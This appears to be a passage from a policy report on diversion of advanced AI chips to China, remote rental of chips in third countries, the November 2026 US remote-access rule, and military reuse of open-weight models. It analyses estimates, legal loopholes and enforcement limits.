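Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval, and its low end of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate. The narrower interval is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, because they then tend to cancel. It is less justified if one of the methods is wrong, and the estimates also share some evidence, since five of the 12 diversion cases appear on the resale list. The wider intervals of the separate estimates seem a better guide to the uncertainty. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its own diversion model assigns a fair amount of probability to lower totals.

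### Do the two largest cases overlap?

Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate schemes. Company-1, the front buyer in the Super Micro indictment, appeared to be a different company from Megaspeed, and press reports named Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia and the server builder Aivres. The superseding indictment of December 2026 casts doubt on this separation. The US attorney in Manhattan said the defendants diverted servers "on behalf of, among others, Megaspeed and its customers", according to Oreskovic.

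This connects the schemes, but it doesn't show that the list counts the same chips twice. The Megaspeed row covers hardware that Megaspeed imported in its own name, while the Super Micro row covers servers that Company-1 ordered. If Company-1's servers went straight to China for Megaspeed's customers, they never entered Megaspeed's import figures, and the two rows don't overlap. They overlap only if Megaspeed first imported some of those servers in its own name. That is possible, but the public allegations don't establish whether it happened.

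At worst, the Megaspeed row duplicates the Super Micro row entirely, and the hand calculation at 25% detection falls from 610,000 to about 435,000. Raising the detection rate from 25% to 35% would have the same effect. But the indictment also makes it less plausible that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, a possibility Epoch AI had allowed for. Prosecutors now allege that the company "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology, according to AP. On balance, the new charges are probably a reason to widen the estimate rather than cut it.

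### Earlier estimates and a check from trade data

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its simulation covered shell companies that buy small lots from resellers and working cloud companies that buy large volumes directly and re-export a portion. CNAS also searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

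*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted through 2025, with a 90% interval from about 194,000 to 1.3 million. It added CNAS's figure of 140,000 for 2024 to 312,000 from a new simulation for 2025. Because part of the CNAS figure was older A100s, each worth about a third of an H100, Epoch AI converts it to 103,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro indictment, which arrived during the work, raised the 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

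The three estimates agree to within their wide intervals, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its method for the resale market, including the range of sales per vendor, from CNAS too. All three rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the later estimates contain the same error. The list of cases is a more independent source, but with a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80%, it could have agreed with almost any resale figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* and the chip-ownership totals it documents don't add any confirmation, because the group included its smuggling estimate in those totals in April 2026.

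Trade statistics offer a better test. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Importers in China have little reason to hide restricted chips from customs, because selling them there is legal, but smugglers in Malaysia have a strong reason to. At the price per chip in the Super Micro row, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 100,000 chips moving through Malaysia alone, roughly a fifth of Epoch AI's median chip count.

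Mismatches like this can have innocent causes. If Malaysian servers pass through Singapore, for example, China may record them as Malaysian while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Still, this evidence points to a flow in the billions of dollars, and it doesn't depend on dealers' claims or on a guess about detection.

### Nvidia's account

For much of this period, Nvidia publicly maintained that there was no diversion to estimate. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and on another occasion dismissed reports of diversion as "tall tales", according to CyberScoop's opinion article *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026).

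Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reports that after the March 2026 indictment, a spokesperson called diversion "a losing proposition across the board" because Nvidia gives diverted systems no service or support. The lack of support may well make smuggled chips less useful, and ChinaTalk also doubts how well large clusters run without Nvidia's help. But it also means that servers that can't go back to Nvidia for repair won't appear in its repair records.

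Huang's position moved further in December 2026. On 1 December he wrote to two House committees that "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." In his statement for the Senate two days later, he wrote only, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" (Hanson 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). He also conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. At the hearing he went beyond his written statement and said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia still maintains that it complied with the export rules.

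Whether diversion happens is therefore no longer in dispute. But none of these statements includes a number, so they don't help to choose between 200,000 and 1.5 million.

### What the figures can and cannot show

The figures are good enough to show that more than a small number of chips have been diverted. Prosecutors tie $510 million of servers to one scheme over three weeks in spring 2025, which is about 29,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's conversion rate. That count excludes every other case and anything else the scheme may have diverted that year.

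The estimates are much worse at showing timing. Epoch AI publishes quarterly figures, but it spread the 2024 total across the quarters in line with Nvidia's H100 production three months earlier, so any rise during 2024 reflects an assumption about supply. The estimates also stop at the end of 2025. Since then, prosecutors have broken up at least one very large scheme and the US government has allowed some legal sales to resume. Both should reduce smuggling, but nobody has measured whether they did.

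Percentages are hard to compare because authors count different chips. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at roughly a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's figures imply about 16%, partly because its total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about a million that Chinese customers rent abroad. Without those, the share is about 25%. Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, adds the rented chips to the smuggled ones and gets "almost half" in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026).

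## Remote use of chips in third countries

Chinese companies can use chips in other countries over a network without possessing them, which is called remote access. Counts of smuggled hardware exclude these chips because they never enter China. ChinaTalk puts the number rented abroad at about a million H100-equivalents, well above Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China. Both figures are uncertain, but renting may well be the larger channel.

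In a typical arrangement, a company in Shanghai might sign a contract to use, say, 2,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data centre. Its engineers log in remotely, upload their training data, train the model and download its weights. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes, which can be downloaded in less than half an hour over a one-gigabit connection. The company can then cancel the contract and run the model in China on whatever chips it has.

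Training data can be much bulkier than weights. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending that much data over the internet would have been slow. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

### Why renting was not exporting

US export rules apply to items, and a customer who rents a chip remotely receives neither the chip nor its design. BIS said in a January 2009 opinion that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company was not exporting anything when it let foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they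 couldn't download it.

As a result, a data centre in Malaysia could lawfully rent a Beijing company chips that nobody could lawfully ship there. The barred company still got its model, even though the controls on physical shipments and the rental market were both working as designed.

Some limits applied to remote use. In May 2025 BIS warned that a seller might need a licence if it knew a cloud provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, which covers licensed sales of certain chips to China itself, requires the recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. But ordinary commercial rentals outside China were legal until November 2026.

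### Buying through a subsidiary

Instead of renting servers, some Chinese companies can buy them through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, and the parent then uses them over the internet. Unlike a rental, this involves an export to a Chinese-owned buyer, and BIS has required a licence for such exports since November 2023.

For about a year, though, some sellers could doubt whether that requirement still applied. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document dated 31 May, explains why. The 2023 requirement was originally a separate clause about end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter could take this to mean that the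 older requirement no longer applied either, and conclude that a Malaysian company with a Chinese parent could be treated like any other Malaysian company.

BIS answered that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. Its guidance stopped new purchases but allowed bona fide data centres, "until further notice", to go on using and servicing the chips they already had.

How many chips had arrived is unclear. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which one person in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. If that is right, the number is comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of all the chips smuggled into China, and would be in addition to it, since these chips stayed outside China. However, the figure comes from a single anonymous source, and the report names no buyer. Nvidia told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company,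 because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter. Server builders and resellers, which make many of the sales, may not have seen that letter, but it still makes a very large number somewhat harder to believe.

### Renting from a foreign cloud

The best-documented rental is in Indonesia. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced 32 Nvidia GB200 racks, worth about $100 million, from the server builder Aivres to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of about 2,300. Indosat had arranged to rent them to INF Tech, a Shanghai company. The chips went to the destination stated in the paperwork, and the deal appears to have complied with US rules at the time.

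In March 2026 the *Journal* reported a much bigger plan, in which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was working with a company called Aolani Cloud to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani was buying a data centre's worth of hardware because one customer wanted it, so the arrangement differed from a purchase by ByteDance mainly in who the legal buyer was. Under existing controls, a ByteDance subsidiary would have needed a licence to buy the chips, but an independent cloud company did not.

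### Renting through a reseller

A cloud provider can also rent computing capacity to another company that rents it out again. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that the Chinese technology group Tencent was using most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips near Osaka. The chips belonged to Datasection, a Japanese company, and the contract went through a third party.

Reporters identified the customer in that case, and Datasection may well have known who it was too. Identifying users is harder when a reseller buys a large block of capacity and sells it in slices. The data centre's operator then sees only one tenant and a lot of encrypted traffic. It can tell that the chips are busy and how much power they draw, but it has to rely on the reseller to say who is using them. Chip designers have the same problem with hardware resellers, except that a remote user can be gone by the end of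 the month and leave no server behind to find.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its stated purpose was to keep companies from using third-country data centres to get around the controls on shipments (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the current US government term for AI.) The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the text, an unusual arrangement that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked on (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

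The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public has commented (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027.

The rule puts the new requirement on the chips and doesn't turn remote access into an export, so most of BIS's 2009 position still stands. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The supply can be direct or indirect, so the requirement still applies if there is a reseller in between, provided the exporter knows about the customer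 behind it. Knowledge has its usual broad meaning.

BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule is therefore not a ban, and some Chinese customers may keep their access with a licence.

#### Later changes of use

Suppose a data centre in Bangkok buys 2,000 H100s to serve Thai hospitals, but the hospitals never sign up, and the operator wants to rent the chips to a company in Shenzhen instead. The chips would stay in Bangkok, and the original seller told the truth, but under the new rule the operator needs a licence before making the switch. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies even if the operator bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter. The rule can reach the operator because US law already counts a change of end use within a country as a transfer.

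Export law normally has a *de minimis* exception for foreign-made products with only a little controlled American content. Companies cannot use it when they know the chips are going to a use that the new rule covers, so the operator cannot claim the exception on the grounds that the chips are a small part of a foreign-made machine.

#### Existing services

Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to such customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security says operators that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

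This penalty is unusual, probably because it is difficult to point to an export or transfer that the operator made without a licence if the chips arrived legally and the customer hasn't changed. BIS can instead threaten to block the next shipment. That threat is serious for a cloud that expects to replace its chips every few years, but less so for a company that set up one data centre for one Chinese customer and plans to buy nothing more.

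#### The exemption for recommendations

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product to show someone. BIS argues that these don't pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, ByteDance and Alibaba, which run some of the largest recommender systems in the world, would need licences for ordinary business.

But applying the exemption requires knowing what the chips are being used for, and cloud providers don't usually inspect their customers' programs.

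### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The threshold of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) equals about 758 H100s, since each H100 has a TPP of about 15,832. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips that stay within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,403 | 300 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 |
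| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

All the large rentals described above far exceed the threshold, while a university group renting a few dozen chips falls far below it. Counting each chip as a B200, the Indonesian deal is about seven times the threshold, the Osaka deal 45 times and the ByteDance plan 108 times.

A company can still do a fair amount below the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. With 757 such chips, the training would have taken about five months instead of two. That is slow but workable, although V3 is two years old and leading developers now train with far more computing power.

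The threshold also applies to the capacity a customer rents at one time, regardless of how long they rent it. Renting 757 H100s for a year provides as much computation as renting about 4,500 for two months, but only the second customer's data centre needs a licence.

#### One customer, several providers

A Chinese company that wants 3,000 H100s, about four times the threshold, could rent 750 from each of four unrelated cloud providers, in Japan, India, Norway and Kenya. A single data centre would need a licence to supply all 3,000. Each provider would supply about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold, and would have no reason to know about the other three.

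BIS anticipated part of this by applying the threshold to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A cloud therefore can't divide one customer between two connected buildings and count each separately. The four clouds in the example aren't connected in this way. The customer could connect them with its own software, but it's unclear whether that would make the data centres "linked", and companies will presumably put such questions to BIS during the comment period. Even if it would, each cloud would have to know about the connection.

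Splitting chips among distant clouds slows the training of a single model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and this is much slower between continents than within a building. The threshold is therefore a real obstacle to one big training run. Four clouds can do about as well as one at work that divides into independent parts, such as serving a finished model to users, generating training data, or running hundreds of small experiments, so the threshold is a much weaker obstacle to that work.

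It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each covered customer separately or to all of them together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to supply to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Under the first reading, a cloud provider could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a licence, but under the second, it would exceed the limit with just two of them.

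### Licences for five more countries

The other main part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the buyer is or what the exporter knows about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others.

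This partly makes up for the weakness of the remote-access control, which doesn't require a seller who has heard nothing suspicious to apply for a licence. A seller to Malaysia has to apply regardless, so BIS can ask about the buyer's owners and tenants before the chips leave. It couldn't have done so in the Osaka case, because Japan isn't on the list.

An exemption covers buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. In return, the exporter must file reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres in Malaysia without a licence for each shipment. The exemption doesn't extend to the remote-access control, so the company still needs a licence if it knows the chips will serve a large Chinese customer.

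Governments in the region responded carefully. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres should comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, 2026, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). The government is also seeking "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

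These governments have a strong reason to cooperate. The Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. But they may also resent the crackdown, which Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. That seems too strong, since the rule allows licences and exempts American companies, but local cloud providers now have to wait for licences when competitors such as Amazon and Microsoft don't.

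### Objections to the rule

People in Washington who had wanted the rule for years welcomed it. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Complaints have come mainly from the companies that must comply and from their lawyers.

One complaint about the rule is that it makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers remotely. An operator that built such a data centre in 2025 could point to BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. If BIS now argues that some of these deployments were already illegal, the operator could face an investigation for following the agency's published position. It would have a good defence if it bought chips for its own business and then rented them out.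 The defence looks weaker if a Chinese company chose the hardware, guaranteed the payments and took the whole building, because BIS could argue that the chips were "for" that company from the start and needed a licence under the 2023 requirement.

Cloud providers also object to the work involved. They have to find out who owns each large customer, ask resellers about their own customers, add up capacity across linked sites, and notice when any of this changes. Adding up capacity is the easiest of these tasks, because providers already bill by the chip-hour. The threshold also limits the number of customers who are difficult to check. At $2 per chip-hour, 757 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a company spending that much can expect some questions. Resold capacity is harder to check, because what look like a few hundred small users may be one large one.

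Finding the customer's ultimate parent is the more serious problem. In the suitcase case, the *Journal* reported that the Chinese company first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When checks there became stricter, it set up a Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore holding company above it. A cloud provider that asked for the usual registration papers would have seen a Malaysian customer with Malaysian directors. To find the parent, it would have needed the offshore company's records, and many jurisdictions keep such records private.

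Megaspeed shows how hard it can be to trace a company's links to China. Two years after the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, C4ADS could still say only that the company's owners "may have ties" to China. A compliance officer who relies on a questionnaire is unlikely to find out more.

A start-up founded in Beijing may also move its headquarters to Singapore while keeping most of its engineers in China. Whether it still counts as headquartered in China then depends partly on where its management is actually based, which reasonable people can disagree about even with all the documents. BIS requires the seller to make enquiries in such cases, but a careful seller may instead refuse any company with a Chinese founder. That would block more of the barred companies, but also many that the rule was not meant to cover.

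### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule controls exports and transfers of chips, so it appears not to cover data centres inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia uses chips that nobody has exported, and US law defines an in-country transfer as one that takes place in a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) had proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, a much milder measure than requiring a licence to serve them.

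The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 export-control statute so that BIS could control remote access directly, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. BIS could then regulate chip rentals wherever the chip was and however long it had been there. It would also have a stronger legal basis for acting against existing services, whereas now it has to threaten to restrict future shipments.

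The bill wouldn't impose any particular limit. BIS would still have to write the rules, decide how much computing power is too much, and find out who the customers are.

The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in September 2024, but the Senate didn't act before that Congress ended. The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. It will also lapse unless the Senate passes it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

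## Approved chips and models put to other uses

Repurposing means putting an item to a different use without moving it or changing who holds it. For example, the Malaysian company with chips for detecting bank fraud might win a contract to analyse an army's drone footage and use the chips for that. Because only the use changes, the control is only as good as someone's ability to check that the company is keeping its promise about what the chips are for.

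### What the US rules forbid

BIS reviews chip exports under a general rule on military use and a stricter one on military intelligence. The general rule, *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, covers items that go into military equipment or that support its operation, maintenance, development or production. Its military end users are the armed services, the national police, most government intelligence bodies, and anyone whose work is meant to support a military end use. The rule requires a licence to send Russia or Belarus any item subject to US export law, but for China it covers only a list of items. AI chips generally need a licence for China anyway, and BIS applies a presumption of refusal if the chips are for the military.

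Whether the drone contract is a problem under this rule therefore depends on which country's army it is for. Work for China's army is the kind of work the rule is meant to cover. Malaysia isn't one of the seven countries the rule names, so work for its army would fall outside the rule, though it might still break a licence that specified fraud detection.

The stricter rule, BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, covers everything subject to US export law rather than a list of items. A seller needs a licence if it knows the item is for military intelligence in China, Russia, Iran or several other countries. Both rules apply to an item intended "entirely or in part" for the forbidden purpose, so they cover a cluster used for missile design only one night a week.

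BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explains how export controls apply to AI. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a party headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who provide support or services for such training may also need a licence. The requirement also applies to chips the provider has already installed, so chips that were supplied legally can need a new licence even if they are not moved.

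The statement is about training, so it doesn't directly address a provider that runs a finished model for an intelligence agency, although the military-intelligence rule might. It also leaves out ordinary military work such as logistics. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* had proposed a wider control on what Americans may do for foreign militaries, which would have covered support for military end users, military production and intelligence end users.

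Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*, a law firm note, points out that the May 2025 statement puts cloud providers on notice about Chinese customers, which may let BIS treat a provider as having known what a customer was doing. BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List for the training the statement describes, even if the company broke no rule. This power is useful because it is difficult to prove that someone broke a promise about use.

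Under the January 2026 rule, exporters make a version of this promise when they apply to send H200-class chips to China. They certify that the end-use and end-user controls don't prohibit the deal, and they list any remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China or seven other places. The Bureau of Industry and Security intends to check the certifications routinely, by "any methods it deems appropriate".

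### Whether anyone can enforce a promise about use

For a promise like this to be enforceable, four things have to be true:

1. The forbidden use differs from the permitted one.
2. The difference leaves a trace.
3. Someone outside the organisation can see the trace.
4. The forbidden use needs enough computing power to stand out.

Some forbidden work clearly does differ from civilian work. A laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, requested chips for electromagnetic and infrared modelling, according to *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The laboratory presumably wanted to model how objects look to radar and heat sensors, which a bank, for example, has no reason to do.

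Armies also want AI for office work. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system that could do "multilingual translation, key information extraction, intelligent Q&A, intelligent document generation", along with flight-path analysis and image comparison. A shipping company might order most of the same things. BIS often avoids having to separate military from civilian uses by restricting users instead. Morrison Foerster calls the November 2026 rule an end-use control, but apart from its exemption for recommender systems, the rule depends on who gets the computing power and how much. Those criteria are easier to write into a rule, but they bring back the problem of hidden owners.

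Different uses may look the same on the chip. Training a model to recognise crops in satellite photographs involves the same arithmetic as training it to recognise airfields, but on different numbers. Engineers have ways to tell training from other workloads, but these don't necessarily show what the training is for. The training data, the contract, the payments and the people on the project are usually better evidence of purpose.

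Outsiders rarely see approved chips and models being put to other uses. PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, published a paper describing how its researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code and then trained a domestic model on the summaries, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The domestic model was to run entirely inside military networks. OpenAI could in principle have noticed the code submitted to GPT-3.5, but it could not see what the domestic model did afterwards. The public knows about the project because the researchers chose to publish their work.

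The assumption about computing power is probably the weakest of the four. Avellar and Grunewald concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need an exceptionally large amount. The PLA laboratory in McFaul and Bresnick's example asked for sixteen H100s, which is two servers, or about 2% of the capacity at which the November 2026 rule starts to apply. A large user can also hide by setting up or buying a company whose stated business would explain the heavy use.

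A broad promise of "no military use" is nearly impossible to enforce with technical evidence alone. A narrower promise is easier to enforce because an auditor can compare the logs with it. If a company promises that 400 chips will run only one bank's fraud model, the auditor can question any job that does not fit that description. But few buyers would accept such terms, since they pay for general-purpose chips so that they can change how they use them.

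### Three hard cases

#### The shared university cluster

A university might buy a cluster that its engineers use for both medical imaging and missile guidance. A seller that knows about the missile work can't legally justify the sale by pointing to the medical work. But the seller may know only that the buyer is a university. Most of the Chinese institutions that C4ADS found buying restricted chips have ties to the government and the defence industry, but those ties don't show which jobs ran on the chips.

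The cluster's records could show which account ran each job, but the university keeps them. Even accurate records may not show which project a job was for if the same professor works on both projects and a method for cleaning up infrared images is useful to both.

One case in the Reuters review shows how checks on users and checks on uses can give different answers. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social-media posts. Someone looking for weapons work would have let this through, while someone checking the institution would have stopped it. (Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China at all.)

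Treating the whole university as a military user is the workable answer, and it also cuts off the medical researchers.

#### The commercial model that an army adopts later

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia chips and released it to the public. Military buyers then asked for DeepSeek models by name. In January 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek "extensive technical support" (Moolenaar, 2026).

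It is hard to identify a promise about the chips that anyone broke. If DeepSeek declared that it would use them to train a commercial language model, it did what it declared. The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale, and the PLA requests for DeepSeek that McFaul and Bresnick describe date from 2025, after the training. The use of the chips also did not change when a PLA unit installed the finished model on other machines.

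To cover this case, the promise would have to extend to everything made with the chips. The committee's chairman wants similar H200 rules, which would "effectively and reliably" deny military users the kind of access they got from DeepSeek. But a developer that publishes its weights can't keep such a promise, because it doesn't know who downloads them. The letter calls for rigorous enforcement even if that ends H200 exports to China altogether.

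McFaul and Bresnick instead argue that limiting the computing power of China's commercial laboratories should also slow the military, because those laboratories produce the country's best models and the PLA adopts them. This seems right, but it is an argument for limiting how many chips China gets, and it gives no reason to trust a promise about how the chips will be used.

#### The translation model

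A translation agency can use a model to translate product manuals, and an intelligence service can use the same model in the same way to translate intercepted messages. The military-intelligence rule can still apply to the intelligence service because the rule covers users, but a check on how the model behaves would not distinguish the two.

The model may be less useful to the intelligence service than to the agency. Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, warns that PLA analysts risk losing objectivity if their models have to conform to Communist Party ideology. A loss of objectivity would affect assessments more than translations.

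### Openly released models

Developers publish the weights of open-weight models for anyone to download, so these models have no declared destination to be diverted from. US export rules also largely exempt freely available software and technology. The only remaining restraint is the licence that comes with the download, and some licences allow almost any use.

The best-known test of a licence clause involved Meta's Llama. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper from that June by six Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They had used about 100,000 records of military dialogue to adapt a 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions and intelligence work. They claimed that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered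 service.

Meta's terms for Llama banned military use and espionage. The company called the PLA's use of the model unauthorised, but it couldn't take the weights back. A few days later it made Llama available to US defence agencies and contractors, which suggests that it objected mostly to the Chinese military using the model, rather than to military use in general.

ChatBIT also shows that such an adaptation takes little computing power. Training needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). If the dialogues averaged 500 tokens, one pass through them would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. An H100 running at a realistic 40% of its peak would finish in under three hours, and a full server in about 20 minutes, so no rule based on large amounts of computing power would cover it.

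Military interest has since moved towards Chinese models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. McFaul and Bresnick describe what the PLA has asked suppliers for, as does *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of a congressional report.

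| Date of notice | Models named | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network, with local adaptation | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range, including "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
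| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" was probably asking for a model derived from Meta's Llama. DeepSeek's best-known model with 70 billion parameters is a version of Llama that DeepSeek retrained on answers from its own R1 model.

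These notices are good evidence of what the PLA wants but weaker evidence of what it has, because a request doesn't show that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. According to IANS, the congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick say that their data can't show how much the PLA relies on American chips either. Nvidia's chief executive has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them, and many of the notices require domestic technology. But the researchers found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, so at least some units seem willing to try using it.

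Research papers provide evidence closer to actual use. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, including over 60 that an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, had studied. In one, researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware during simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. In another, from 2024, the National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could carry it and keep working when communications were cut. These papers show working prototypes, but not all of them show that an American model was involved, since engineers shrink their own models in the same way. But the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* concludes that models built partly from Western ones are in military and public-security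 use, and adds that they may have lost the originals' safety guardrails.

The licence would not have stopped most of this. DeepSeek's earlier model licence banned military use "in any way", but the company released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such clause, so a PLA unit that uses R1 does not breach its terms. The US military and its contractors have also shown strong interest in OpenAI's open-weight models, according to a *Wired* report cited in CSET's *The AI arms race's sneakiest tactic* (2026).

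An open model is hard to trace after its release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the China committee, describes how a user can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The committees' chairmen want a standard that would let buyers identify the underlying model. That could help an American company find out what it has bought, but a military unit running a renamed model on an isolated network has no reason to comply.

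## Models that leave the developer's control

Developers of open-weight models give up control on purpose by publishing the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers use the model over the internet. A closed model can still leak if someone steals the weights, trains another model on its answers, or resells access to people the developer has barred.

An inspector may notice that a diverted server is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Each further copy costs almost nothing. Unlike a server, which customs officers can seize, a model file can't be recalled once strangers have copied it.

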